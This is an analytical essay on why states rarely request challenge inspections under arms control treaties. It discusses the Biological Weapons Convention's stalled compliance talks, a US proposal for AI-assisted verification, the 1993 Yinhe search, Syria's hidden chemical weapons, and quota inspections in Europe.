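The Trench proposes that the treaty's members go further and bar any complaint based on evidence that a consultative meeting has already found insufficient. This rule would have stopped Russia's complaint, but it could also stop one made honestly. The accused country can block a consensus, so the meeting might not endorse even strong evidence. Members would need a way other than consensus to decide which evidence was insufficient.

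The dispute continued even after the Council's refusal. Lentzos notes that nothing prevents Russia from asking for more meetings or investigations. In August 2023 Russia told the treaty's members that its questions were still pending and that a country could start consultations as many times as it liked.

### The convention since the vote

The treaty's ninth review conference opened in Geneva less than four weeks after the vote. Members normally use these conferences to examine how each article is working, but Russia would not let the final document mention the consultative meeting or the Security Council vote along with their outcomes, and other countries blocked the wording Russia wanted on Articles V and VI. The conference ended without a formal review of the treaty, and members barely managed to agree on a programme of work until the next conference, in 2027.

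That programme includes a working group on strengthening the convention, whose subjects include compliance and verification. The group was supposed to finish in December 2025 but didn't, and the members' annual meeting the following week lasted only one day because Russia blocked the agenda. The members gave the group three more week-long sessions in 2026. One idea in its draft report was to create another working group to develop measures for checking compliance, possibly including legally binding ones.

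The group had five days of negotiation left at the end of its August 2026 session, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Delegates had made progress on a system for reviewing new science but were still far apart on trade in biological materials and equipment, which some countries want to make easier and others want to remain free to restrict.

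### The American proposal for AI-based verification

While these talks were under way, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement was unexpected because the United States had rejected the inspection protocol in 2001 and had since shown little interest in a replacement.

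Trump spent less than two minutes of his 58-minute speech on the subject, and the White House published no plan. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected international oversight of AI the same week. The administration was offering to use AI to enforce a treaty while opposing international control of AI.

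Russia called the idea "brilliant", as Fluegel (2025) notes in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?* suggested that the two governments might discuss the proposal separately from the war in Ukraine. Fluegel urged diplomats to worry less about the technical details and use the president's interest before it faded. Washington had offered nothing further by early December.

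The American delegation gave the details at a lunchtime event it held in Geneva on 15 December 2025. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* gives a disappointed account of the event. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, said that AI could help governments fill in the treaty's annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect an attack early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He presented verification as only a possible later use of AI, and his closing paragraph mentioned verification but not AI. The United States submitted no working paper to the negotiators.

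Only 99 of the treaty's 184 members submitted a declaration in 2022, and no international body analyses the ones that arrive. Software could make the forms easier to complete and compare them with scientific papers and other public information. But the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon, so if a program flagged an unusual purchase, that would usually be only a reason to ask questions. If a government refused to answer them or admit visitors, the other members would still have to rely on Articles V and VI. Fluegel reports that specialists disagree about how useful AI would be for verification, but that none expects it to fill the gap in the treaty by itself.

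The political opportunity also looked smaller a year later. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an August commentary on calls for an agreement to stop people using AI to make biological weapons, Lewis (2026) sees little interest in formal agreements of any kind. Lewis describes Russia's thinking as unclear and doubts that Russia or China is willing to discuss AI risks seriously with the United States.

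## Why do states hold back from a formal accusation?

Governments rarely explain why they did not request an inspection, so outsiders have to infer the reasons from what they did instead. The usual suggestions are that an inspection that finds nothing would appear to clear the accused country, that a request exposes intelligence sources, and that the accused country may retaliate. Governments may also hold back because the requesting country bears the burden while every treaty member benefits, because private pressure, sanctions or force seem to work better, or because good relations with the accused country matter more to them.

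The evidence best supports the explanations that a formal accusation does serious political damage and that states have easier options. The threat of retaliation in kind explains less of their reluctance. Fear of a failed inspection and the wish to protect secrets are both plausible reasons, but they are hard to tell apart because they lead governments to behave in the same way.

### When inspectors find nothing

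An inspection may find no violation because the accused country is innocent, because the inspectors looked in the wrong place, or because they arrived after the evidence was removed. Greengarden quotes Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law, who warned that an inspection could serve to declare the "innocence" of a state that other members still doubt.

Suppose a government believes there is an 80% chance that its neighbour is making nerve agent at a certain plant. Inspectors have a 40% chance of finding proof if it is, and will find nothing if it isn't.

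The inspection has a 32% chance (80% of 40%) of confirming a violation and a 68% chance of finding no proof. That 68% consists of a 48% chance that the neighbour is cheating and the inspectors missed it, and a 20% chance that it is innocent. After a clean report, the chance that the neighbour is cheating is therefore 48 divided by 68, or about 71%.

The inspection has barely changed what a careful observer should believe. But newspapers will report that inspectors found no chemical weapons, and the neighbour will say the matter is closed.

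Greengarden replies that a government can ask for another inspection after a clean report, because the treaty sets no limit on requests. In the example, a second inspection with the same chance of success would raise the overall chance of confirmation to 51%. If it also found nothing, the chance that the accused state was cheating would still be 59%. In practice, however, a state that had moved its nerve agent before the first inspection would be no easier to catch on the second, and a repeated request would look more like harassment.

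### When a request is worth making

Whether to ask depends on what the government stands to gain and lose. Let *B* be the value to it of a confirmed violation and *F* the cost of a clean report. Let *C* be the cost of asking, which it pays whatever the inspectors find. This includes the anger of the accused government, the effort of winning support on the Executive Council and any intelligence it gives away. On average, a request pays if

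0.32 × *B* > 0.68 × *F* + *C*

If a state loses 10 units from a clean report and 6 from asking, the right-hand side comes to 12.8. Confirmation must then be worth more than 40 units to the state, four times its loss from a clean report. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Confirmation must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 |
| The accuser is certain that there is a violation | 30 |
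| Inspectors have an 80% chance of finding a violation, not 40% | 15 |
| A clean report costs only 2, because the public understands how little it proves | 23 |
| Sanctions without an inspection would bring a certain gain of 8 | 65 |

In this example, doubling the inspectors' chance of success helps much more than removing all doubt about the neighbour's guilt. A government with excellent intelligence that a weapons programme exists can still be right not to request an inspection if it expects the other side to empty the building during the several days' notice.

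The calculation omits some benefits of requesting an inspection. Inspectors may report locked rooms and missing records, which support the accusation without proving it. If the neighbour is innocent, a clean report also has some value to an accuser that wants to know the truth.

Some accusers may also gain from the act of asking, as Russia probably did with its 2022 complaint about Ukrainian laboratories.

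### The search of the Yinhe

A failed search harmed the United States in 1993. In July its intelligence agencies concluded that the Yinhe, a Chinese container ship, was carrying two ingredients of poison gas, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride, to Iran. John Tkacik, then a China analyst at the State Department, recalled in an interview excerpted in *Spy vs Spy* (Van Heijst, 2018) that officials considered the information "solid gold".

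The Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet taken effect, so the United States had no treaty right to a search. It also faced a problem familiar from challenge inspections, because the CIA feared that if Washington revealed what it knew, China would get rid of the evidence. American diplomats therefore began by asking only whether Chinese law allowed the sale of such a chemical. They did not want to mention the ship until it had left Chinese ports.

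At first the Americans quietly asked China to turn the ship Yinhe around. In early August China made the dispute public, denied the charge and accused the United States of bullying. American warships and aircraft followed the ship. Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, said that the United States had "reliable information" and was determined to inspect it, according to The Independent's *US cargo threat*.

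China finally agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials led it, with Americans and Chinese present. The Americans went straight to the container they suspected and found toys, ballpoint pens and other harmless goods. The search of the ship's 600 containers found neither chemical.

The Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship* reported that the Chinese government demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages. The State Department called the inconvenience "unfortunate" but did not apologise. According to Tkacik, China afterwards cited the Yinhe whenever the Americans said they had intelligence about its arms exports. The failed search had damaged the credibility of accusations unrelated to the ship.

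Some American officials still believed the original intelligence and told reporters privately that the crew must have unloaded or dumped the chemicals on the way, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*. But a search of every container is much more thorough than a few days of inspection at a large chemical plant. If the search had a 95% chance of finding the chemicals, a clean result should have cut an 80% suspicion to about 17%. The officials could stay confident only by assuming the cargo was already gone. Tkacik thought the intelligence might have been wrong or China might have set the Americans up.

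Robert Gates, a former CIA director, worried that the Yinhe episode would make everyone "super-cautious". It may have made Washington less willing to request an inspection of Iran seven years later, but that is a guess. Fear of embarrassment does not always deter states, though. The United States insisted on searching the Yinhe despite the risk. One senior official said afterwards that it hardly mattered whether the chemicals had been on board, as long as other countries noticed that Washington would act.

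### Protecting intelligence sources

A government that makes a detailed accusation may reveal how it got its information. If only six people attended a meeting that the accusation describes, the accused government can work out which of them talked. A request for a challenge inspection carries this risk because the whole Executive Council sees it.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that governments often want to reveal other countries' nuclear violations but hold back to protect their sources and methods. An international organisation can help if it can receive secret information, act on it and keep it secret.

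Carnegie and Carson tested the argument by compiling data on intelligence disclosures and examining all known cases of countries pursuing nuclear weapons. They found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. This supports the idea that governments had been holding information back. It is weaker evidence that the sharing reduced the number of undeclared facilities, since countries start and abandon nuclear programmes for many other reasons.

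Secrecy also has drawbacks. Carnegie and Carson point out that it gives the governments that supply intelligence a subtle influence over the organisation and conflicts with the organisation's commitment to openness. In *International Verification and Intelligence*, Acton (2014) likewise sees risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors, but considers sharing intelligence critical to effective verification.

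Better confidentiality at the OPCW would only partly reduce states' reluctance to make a formal accusation. A government can pass information to the International Atomic Energy Agency without being named, but a state that requests a challenge inspection through the OPCW cannot stay anonymous, however well the organisation protects the evidence.

A wish to protect sources could explain why the United States did not turn its 2000 charge against Iran into a formal accusation, but it explains the restraint over Syria poorly, because much of the evidence there was already public.

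### When publicity could weaken a treaty

A government may also keep quiet because it thinks exposing one violation would encourage others. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), Carnegie and Carson describe two ways this could happen. Countries that learn cheating is common may expect less disgrace if they cheat too. A country that learns a rival is building a bomb may want its own for protection.

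Their mathematical model has three countries. The first decides whether to break the rules. The second is a powerful enforcer, and only it can see what the first has done. It learns how severely it could punish a violation before deciding whether to expose it. If exposed, the first country can return to compliance or keep violating the rules and accept the punishment. The third country then decides whether to break the rules too. The enforcer has reason to expose the violation if pressure is likely to work, and to stay silent if it cannot reverse the violation and publicity would only alarm the third country.

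Carnegie and Carson compared these predictions with declassified American documents on nuclear proliferation. They found that American leaders obscured violations when they believed that a country's nuclear progress was irreversible and would lead others to break the rules. In other cases, leaders shared what they knew, to reassure other governments and organise punishment. Frequent concealment can undermine confidence that anyone is enforcing the rules.

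This research helps explain why a government might say nothing. It is less useful for the main chemical weapons cases, because the United States publicly accused Iran, Syria and Sudan but did not request a challenge inspection. If publicity had been its main worry, it would have avoided the accusations too.

The private British and American approach to Moscow in 1990 fits better, although the wish to protect Mikhail Gorbachev would have been reason enough to keep it private.

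### Retaliation in kind

A country that is inspected can demand an inspection in return. Tucker lists fear of such retaliation among the considerations that would affect when a state makes a first request and which country it targets. The United States has more to lose from such an exchange than most members because it has many secret military sites and a large chemical industry.

Some governments respond to a challenge with one of their own. When 45 governments sent Russia questions about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, Russia sent questions back. The European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints between governments as well as from individuals, received its first counter-complaints in the cases between Armenia and Azerbaijan that followed their 2020 war. Russia filed a counter-complaint against Ukraine in July 2021.

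The threat of a counter-complaint did not stop Ukraine, which by then had several cases against Russia before the court. The two countries were already in conflict, so another lawsuit could have added little to the risks Ukraine faced. Retaliation is a greater deterrent to a government that still has a working relationship with the country it would accuse.

Fear of a return inspection also does little to explain why smaller states hold back. The four African countries that asked for clarification about Sudan went no further, although they probably have few military secrets that a Sudanese request could expose. Other consequences of a quarrel with Sudan or its friends probably worry them more.

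### One country pays and every member benefits

Exposing a secret nerve agent plant would make every member of the convention safer, but only the state that requested the inspection would make an enemy of the plant's owner. Suppose, in the earlier example, that confirmation is worth 80 units to all the members together but only 20 to the requesting state. On average, the members together would gain 25.6 units from an inspection, against a loss of 12.8, so they should want someone to request it. The requesting state would gain only 6.4 units against the same loss, so it would prefer that another state make the request.

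Governments appear to understand that acting jointly spreads the political risk of an accusation. The 45 countries that questioned Russia about Navalny did so together, but they did not request an inspection. In September 2024, Australia, Canada, Germany and other countries jointly took the first step towards a case against Afghanistan at the International Court of Justice over women's rights, as ASIL's *Human Rights IG Newsletter* (2025) describes.

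But a government that is the victim would receive much of the benefit, so it should be less tempted to wait for others. Britain, where the Salisbury poisoning took place, did not demand an inspection in Russia, and Ukraine hasn't demanded one either, so something else must have held these governments back.

### The extra cost of going first

The first country to request a challenge inspection would face difficulties that later ones might avoid. Members disagree about whether a government must try every form of consultation before requesting one. Greengarden reports that China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must. The European Union disagrees, noting that a draft said members "shall make every effort" to consult first, and that negotiators changed this to the milder "should, whenever possible". The EU has the better argument, but the first requesting state would have to win that argument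 while the accused government prepared for an inspection.

A badly run first inspection could also discredit the procedure. Tucker expected the first inspection to set the tone for later ones, and wrote in 2001 that the longer the procedure went unused, the more politically charged a request would become and the more proof people would expect. If he was right, each year without a request adds to states' reluctance to make one.

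In January 2002 John Bolton of the State Department complained that some members wrongly treated a request for a challenge inspection as an abuse of political power. He said such inspections might in some cases be the best way to settle a concern. The United States had already accused Iran by then, but it did not ask for an inspection there. Cuba had accused the United States of breaking the chemical weapons treaty at the American base in Guantanamo Bay, but it did not ask for an inspection either.

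### Easier ways to act

A government with a grievance has many alternatives to a formal accusation. In *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, a UNIDIR study of the chemical weapons treaty, Trapp and Tang (2021) list the UN Security Council and General Assembly, an investigation by the Secretary-General, criminal prosecutions, and economic sanctions on countries or individuals. Governments can impose their own sanctions without a vote at the OPCW and without the risk that inspectors will report finding no evidence.

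Sanctions also leave the accuser in control. The United States can tighten or lift its measures against Sudan as it likes, but the OPCW would conduct any inspection.

A government that is already convinced of a violation may care more about punishing the accused state than about convincing anyone else. It may then choose sanctions, even though they cannot reveal whether a particular building contains nerve agent. The desire to punish explains the 2018 missile strikes on Syria better than concern for good relations with Damascus, which had already largely broken down.

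Diplomatic relations mattered in the Soviet cases, when Washington wanted arms agreements and later a peaceful settlement in Europe. They can also affect what governments do after a crisis. Jean Pascal Zanders, a specialist in chemical and biological disarmament, told Greengarden in 2019 that states "do not wish to rock the boat". He expected them to return to business as usual as the Syrian war wound down, without formally condemning Syria's past use of chemical weapons.

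### Complaints between states about human rights

Several human rights treaties also let one government formally accuse another. The accusing government usually needs no secret intelligence, since victims and journalists can describe what happened, and it does not have to stake its reputation on a short search of one building. If those two problems were the main reasons states hold back from accusations under weapons treaties, governments would file human rights complaints fairly often.

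States hardly ever make formal accusations against each other at the United Nations. The International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination has allowed its members to file complaints against each other since it took effect in 1969, but none did so for nearly 50 years. In March and April 2018, Qatar filed complaints against Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and Palestine filed one against Israel. These were the first complaints between states under any UN human rights treaty.

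Under this procedure, a committee of independent experts passes the complaint to the accused government, which has three months to reply. If the answer does not satisfy both sides, either can return to the committee, which decides whether it can hear the case. Five conciliators then establish the facts and recommend a settlement, but neither side has to accept it.

Most other UN human rights treaties with a complaint procedure allow a complaint only if both countries have already accepted the procedure. Barely a third of the members of the Convention against Torture have done so, according to Reilly and Trout's *Inter-state Complaints in International Human Rights Law*, a report on a 2021 discussion among specialists. This limits who can complain under those treaties, but it can't explain why states went so long without complaining under the racial discrimination convention, whose procedure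 binds every member.

Graham Coop, a lawyer who took part in the discussion, said states hold back because of the political and diplomatic consequences. A formal complaint can sour relations, and the government that files it has little flexibility afterwards. If it then settles the case, critics may accuse it of bargaining over human rights.

Governments have found ways to complain without formally accusing anyone. In the early 1980s Syria used its regular report to the racial discrimination committee to criticise Israel. The committee asked whether Syria wanted to start a formal case, and Syria declined. In 1997 and 2002 Mexico asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for general opinions on the rights of migrants. The questions were clearly relevant to Mexicans in the United States, but Mexico did not have to allege that the US government had broken any rule.

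### What changed in 2018

The rules had not changed in 2018, so the reason for the sudden complaints must lie with the governments that made them. Qatar's neighbours had already imposed what Qatar called a blockade, so a complaint could do little more damage to relations. Palestine had joined the convention only in 2014, long after its conflict with Israel began.

Saudi Arabia and Israel had also refused to let the International Court of Justice hear disputes under the convention, so the committee was the main route left under the treaty. Qatar could take the United Arab Emirates to the court, and did so the same year. David Keane, a legal scholar at the 2021 discussion, expects governments to use the committee mostly when they cannot reach the court. A court offers a binding judgment and a familiar process, whereas nobody knew how conciliation would work.

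Tamada notes in *Inter-State Communication under ICERD* that the committee regarded these cases as collective enforcement, in which members act to uphold the rules they share. A government does not have to be a victim to complain. Yet all three complaints came from governments with a direct stake in the outcome, as one would expect if others preferred to leave the burden of complaining to somebody else.

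Qatar's two cases stopped in March 2021 after the Gulf states reached a diplomatic settlement. Specialists disagreed about whether the complaints had helped. Jan Eiken, who studies the procedure, credited diplomacy and American mediation, while Tim Eicke, a judge at the European Court of Human Rights, thought that litigation could sometimes bring a government back to negotiations.

Israel argued that Palestine was not a state and could not use the procedure against it. The committee disagreed, though five members dissented. The conciliators' report appeared on 22 August 2024, more than six years after the complaint. They found that segregation, settlement expansion and home demolitions contributed to systemic discrimination against Palestinians. In December 2025 the committee was still urging other countries to help carry out the recommendations, according to Scoop's *State Of Palestine V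 Israel* (2025).

The three cases do not seem to have started a trend. UN Geneva's *Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination Opens One Hundred and Seventeenth* (2026) lists country reviews, urgent situations and individual complaints on the committee's programme for that April, but no new complaint by a state. No later state complaint appears to have reached any other UN human rights committee.

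The European Court of Human Rights has received more cases between states, 28 from 1956 to October 2021, with 16 of them since 2007. Many of the recent ones came from armed conflicts between Georgia and Russia, Ukraine and Russia, and Armenia and Azerbaijan. Governments on good terms have also used the court, but over narrow matters. Slovenia sued Croatia over debts to a Slovenian bank, and Latvia sued Denmark over the extradition of one man. An accusation of making nerve agent would brand the whole government an outlaw, which these complaints did not do.

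### Which explanations can the cases separate?

Governments avoided formal complaints under human rights treaties for decades, even though neither secret intelligence nor failed searches were a major problem there. Those two problems are therefore unlikely to fully explain why states hold back. The political consequences of accusing another state fit the record better. Qatar, Palestine and Russia all complained after relations with the accused had collapsed. But a collapse doesn't always lead to a complaint. The United States did not request inspections of Iran or Syria, and Ukraine has not requested one of Russia.

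Syria is the most informative chemical case because several explanations for holding back don't apply. The United States had public evidence, a known target, almost no relationship to protect and probably enough support to defeat a vote to block an inspection. Its actions are consistent with fear of a retaliatory request, fear that inspectors would report no violation, or a simple preference for punishing the Syrian government.

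The case of Iran in 2000 is harder to explain. A government would make a general accusation and request nothing if it wanted to protect a spy, expected Iran to hide the evidence, or privately doubted its own estimate. Records of the internal debate could show which of these motives applied, as the American memo of 1981 does for the Soviet Union by listing the expected veto as an objection to a complaint.

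Successful deterrence may explain why some requests were never made, but only where nobody cheated, and in these cases governments were convinced that somebody had. Since there has never been a challenge inspection, nobody knows how much it would hurt a country to request one that found no violation. Governments may be overestimating the damage.

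## Does an inspection right deter cheating if nobody uses it?

An unused inspection right can deter cheating, because a government thinking of cheating has to consider what other countries would do if they found out. But Syria hid chemical weapons for 11 years while any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention could have demanded a challenge inspection. That right did not deter Syria, and the record does not show whether it has deterred anyone else.

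### How an unused right could work

The right to request a challenge inspection may deter cheating even if no state uses it, just as a nuclear arsenal may deter an attack without being fired. Suppose a government is considering a secret nerve agent plant. It will need builders, chemists and unusual purchases, any of which a foreign intelligence agency could notice. If the government expects an inspection request to follow, it may decide against the plant, and other states will then have no reason to request an inspection. Requests will therefore be rarer when the threat of inspection is more effective.

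The right might also hamper governments that cheat anyway. A plant that inspectors could enter at a few days' notice has to be small, well disguised or easy to clear, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Defenders of this view can add that by 2023 members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, and that few of the 193 members have faced a serious public accusation.

Let *r* be the chance that cheating leads another member to request an inspection, and *d* the chance that the inspectors then find proof. Let *L* be what the cheating government loses if they do, and *G* what it gains from the weapons. The threat of inspection deters it if

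*r* × *d* × *L* > *G*

The number of past inspections does not appear in the formula. It matters only because governments use experience to estimate *r* and *d*.

### Why the threat could fade

Masterson suggests that because no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, the Assad government may have calculated that it could keep and use some chemical weapons with little risk of a penalty.

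The threat of inspection weakens when serious suspicions lead to no request. If nobody suspects anybody, a year without requests tells a potential cheat nothing. Suppose a government at first thinks it equally likely that other members would request an inspection in half of all serious cases and that they would never request one. It also gives inspectors a 40% chance of finding proof. The next table shows how its estimates change.

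| Serious cases without a request | Chance that the next case brings a request | Loss from exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 10 times the gain |
| 1 | 17% | 15 times |
| 2 | 10% | 25 times |
| 3 | 6% | 45 times |
| 4 | 3% | 85 times |

The starting figures are invented, but the convention has had at least four such cases: Iran in 2000, the attacks in Syria, and the poisonings of Sergei Skripal and Alexei Navalny. The real chance of a request may also have fallen, if Tucker was right that long disuse makes a first request look more extreme.

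### What evidence could settle the question

If every government fears inspection and none cheats, no government will request an inspection. There will also be no requests if governments cheat freely because they know that nobody will make one. The record is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is true.

The amount of cheating would help show whether an unused inspection right deters it, but successful cheats stay hidden. Records of a government's private discussions would be better evidence. They might show that officials abandoned a plan because inspectors could come, or that they dismissed the possibility. Such records seldom become available while the government that wrote them is in power, so the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 is important because it may give researchers access to Syria's. Researchers could also check whether governments changed their behaviour after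 an event that made an inspection request more likely.

### What inspectors have found in Syria

The convention took effect for Syria in October 2013. For the next 11 years, any other member could have requested a challenge inspection there or used a special clause to name suspect sites without risking a blocking vote.

OPCW teams have visited sites with the help of Syria's new government since March 2025. At one site they found decayed barrels buried underground, and laboratories detected two chemical warfare agents in the contents. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), a monthly report dated 24 May, describes a much larger find that month. At several undeclared sites in central Syria and near the northern coast, inspectors found dozens of munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages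 of documents. UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta.

In June Syria corrected the declaration it had inherited from Assad. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in September that Syria had added a production plant, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). Inspectors confirmed in August that 42 empty aerial bombs had been destroyed, the first such confirmation in Syria since 2014. In early November they identified what they believe is equipment for making or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

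| Measure | Latest figure in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Locations that Assad's government had declared | 26 |
| Further locations that may have been involved | More than 100 (May) |
| Locations visited since March 2025 | More than 20 (May) |
| Questions about the declaration still open | 19 of 26 (June) |
| Aerial bombs confirmed destroyed | 42 (August) |

The full extent of the hidden programme is still unknown. Syria's foreign minister said in October that his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents, but that mines, damaged sites and missing records were slowing the work (Xinhua's *وزير خارجية سوريا يعلن تدمير 42 قنبلة جوية كيميائية خلال أغسطس الماضي* (2026)). The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that Syria's UN ambassador also blamed Israeli attacks for impeding some searches. Evidence can disappear even when a government cooperates.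 Syria's army is investigating the disappearance of 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about.

The UN ambassador of Russia, Assad's former protector, told the Security Council that Moscow had "reasonable doubts" about what the OPCW attributed to the old government, and accused the organisation of dragging out the case for more than a decade (The National's *Syria breaks with Assad era as it begins destroying chemical weapon materials* (2026)). The new government has an interest in blaming Assad, but the evidence does not rest on its word, because the OPCW's own inspectors examined the bombs and its designated laboratories analysed the barrels.

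### Why the threat did not deter Assad

Syria's case is strong evidence that the right to request an inspection can fail to deter cheating, but weaker evidence for Masterson's explanation that the lack of a precedent caused the failure, because Assad had other reasons to discount the threat of an inspection.

A challenge inspection in Syria under Assad would probably have missed most of what inspectors have since found. They made the large find 14 months after their visits began, with help from the Syrian authorities. In a challenge inspection, they would have had 84 hours at one site, after several days' notice, and the requesting state would have had to choose that site from more than 100 possible sites. Assad could therefore have expected a request and still thought discovery unlikely.

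The penalty was also light, at least at the OPCW. Syria ignored the 90-day deadline the Executive Council set in July 2020, and in April 2021 the members took away its rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* explains that Syria remained a member and could still attend meetings.

The Executive Council restored those rights by consensus in July 2026. The draft decision had 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Members had originally required Syria to settle every outstanding question first, but they made an exception because the new government was cooperating. The exception gives a new government a reason to reveal its predecessor's weapons, but it does little to deter a leader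 who expects to stay in power.

Assad also had more to gain than most leaders would. He was fighting for survival, and public findings that his forces had used chemical weapons did not stop him. A government at peace would gain much less from a secret stockpile and might fear exposure more. Syria's behavior therefore does not show how such a government would act, and no single case can show how many governments considered cheating and decided against it.

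The finds in Syria could still help test Masterson's explanation. If the hidden munitions date from before October 2013, Assad deceived the OPCW from the start. If Syria made many of them later, the government may have grown bolder as it saw that no one requested an inspection, though the war could also explain the new production. The documents might show whether Syrian officials discussed challenge inspections when they decided what to hide.

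### Could the OPCW carry out an inspection now?

The OPCW has relevant experience from inspecting chemical plants throughout the year and from Syria, where its teams have taken samples and examined old munitions in dangerous conditions. It also practises for a challenge inspection, but it sent only 13 inspectors to the exercise in Slovakia in May 2025, fewer than half the 30 in the fictional case discussed in 2002. Masterson wrote in 2021 that the most recent simulated challenge inspection was in 2011, at a working chemical plant in Bangkok.

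The Syrian missions also suggest that sample results could come too late for a challenge inspection report. Inspectors took four samples from the buried barrels on 11 January 2026, and the OPCW shared a summary of the results with Syria four months later, on 11 May. The final report on a challenge inspection is due within 30 days. The laboratories had no such deadline in Syria, so they might work faster in an emergency.

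Security threats can also disrupt inspections. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March because of threats in the region, and the organisation suspended its work there until the situation improved. An inspection in Sudan, where there is a civil war, could face the same problem with only days to spare.

Money has become the most urgent constraint. About €20 million in unpaid dues, largely American, led to the pause in operations ordered for December, according to Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026). The Secretariat is to use the pause to review its plans for 2027. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that Sabrina Dallafior, the Director-General, also warned of a suspension from 1 January.

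The work in Syria may suffer too. In September the American delegate told the Security Council that a trust fund covered the expected costs of the Syrian missions for 2026 and 2027. But by November, according to Deutsch, an internal OPCW document warned that the destruction of munitions there might have to stop. A month earlier, *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) had warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

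Article IX does not let the OPCW postpone a challenge inspection for lack of money. The OPCW could probably still send a dozen inspectors to a modest site in a peaceful country. A team of 30 with six tonnes of equipment would be much harder to pay for, and even harder to protect in a war zone. The United States has accused Iran, Syria and Sudan of violations, but it is withholding money that the OPCW would need to carry out an inspection if the United States requested one.

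### Should members hold a first inspection to set a precedent?

Masterson wants members to make challenge inspections a normal part of the treaty by rehearsing them every year and requesting a real one. Masterson argues that regular rehearsals would show potential violators that the OPCW "will not balk to initiate such an inspection".

The OPCW cannot initiate a challenge inspection; a government has to request it. Rehearsals can make inspectors quicker and more thorough, which raises the chance that they find something. But the greater doubt is whether a government will request an inspection at all, and rehearsals do not make that more likely.

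A single real request would address this doubt by proving that members do sometimes ask. In the example above, it would raise the estimated chance of a request in the next serious case from 3% to 50%.

A first inspection could strengthen deterrence even if it failed to prove cheating. Masterson concedes that the inspectors might find nothing, and potential cheats would then think less of them. Suppose those cheats cut their estimate of the chance that a request leads to proof from 40% to 10%. The overall chance that cheating leads to a request and then to proof would still be 5%, up from about 1% before the first request.

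That result depends on governments remaining willing to request inspections. If an inspection that found nothing embarrassed the requesting state as badly as the search of the Yinhe embarrassed the United States, other governments might decide never to request one. The estimated chance of another request would then fall again, and the inspectors' reputation would also have suffered.

The choice of the first case therefore matters. Two friendly governments could not stage an inspection to break the taboo, because a request has to set out a genuine concern about a violation. A weak country with few allies would be an easier target, but inspecting it would do little to worry a powerful one. Sudan faces a serious accusation, and published documents might help to identify a site. But the war could keep inspectors out, and the OPCW might struggle to pay for the mission. If the United States made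 the request, it could ease the funding problem by paying its dues first.

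## Which inspections on suspicion or at short notice do states use?

States readily use short-notice inspections when each side has a fixed allowance and doesn't have to accuse anyone. Russia and the United States made 328 such inspections of each other's nuclear bases and related sites between 2011 and 2020. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also makes frequent access visits on its own initiative. States use procedures that start from a suspicion less often, but countries that say they are victims have turned to two of them, investigations by the UN Secretary-General and the clarification article of the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Thailand invoked that article against Cambodia in 2025.

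### Quota inspections of armies in Europe

In September 1986 the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and nearly every European country agreed on the Stockholm Document. It required them to announce large military exercises in advance, so that none could disguise an invasion as a drill. A government that doubted another's compliance could send four inspectors. The host had to admit them within 36 hours of the request, and they had 48 hours to inspect.

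On paper this was close to a challenge inspection, because the requesting government had to give its reasons. But under the document, a dispute over those reasons could not prevent or delay the visit. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. American officers made the first inspection, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk in August 1987. Soviet officers soon inspected NATO exercises, and governments had made about 30 inspections by the end of 1989.

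The Vienna Document replaced the Stockholm Document in 1990, and its later versions no longer require a state to give reasons for an inspection. Governments still have to accept up to three inspections a year but can keep some sensitive areas closed, according to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). They also exchange yearly figures on their forces and visit some of each other's units to check the figures. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, they carried out roughly a hundred or more inspections and visits a year.

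The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, in force from 1992, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles and combat aircraft. Each country had to accept a quota of inspections, which was larger if it had more declared units, and it could not refuse a visit to a declared site within that quota. Members carried out several thousand inspections. They could also ask to inspect an area outside the declared sites, but the host could refuse, and these visits were capped at less than a quarter of its quota.

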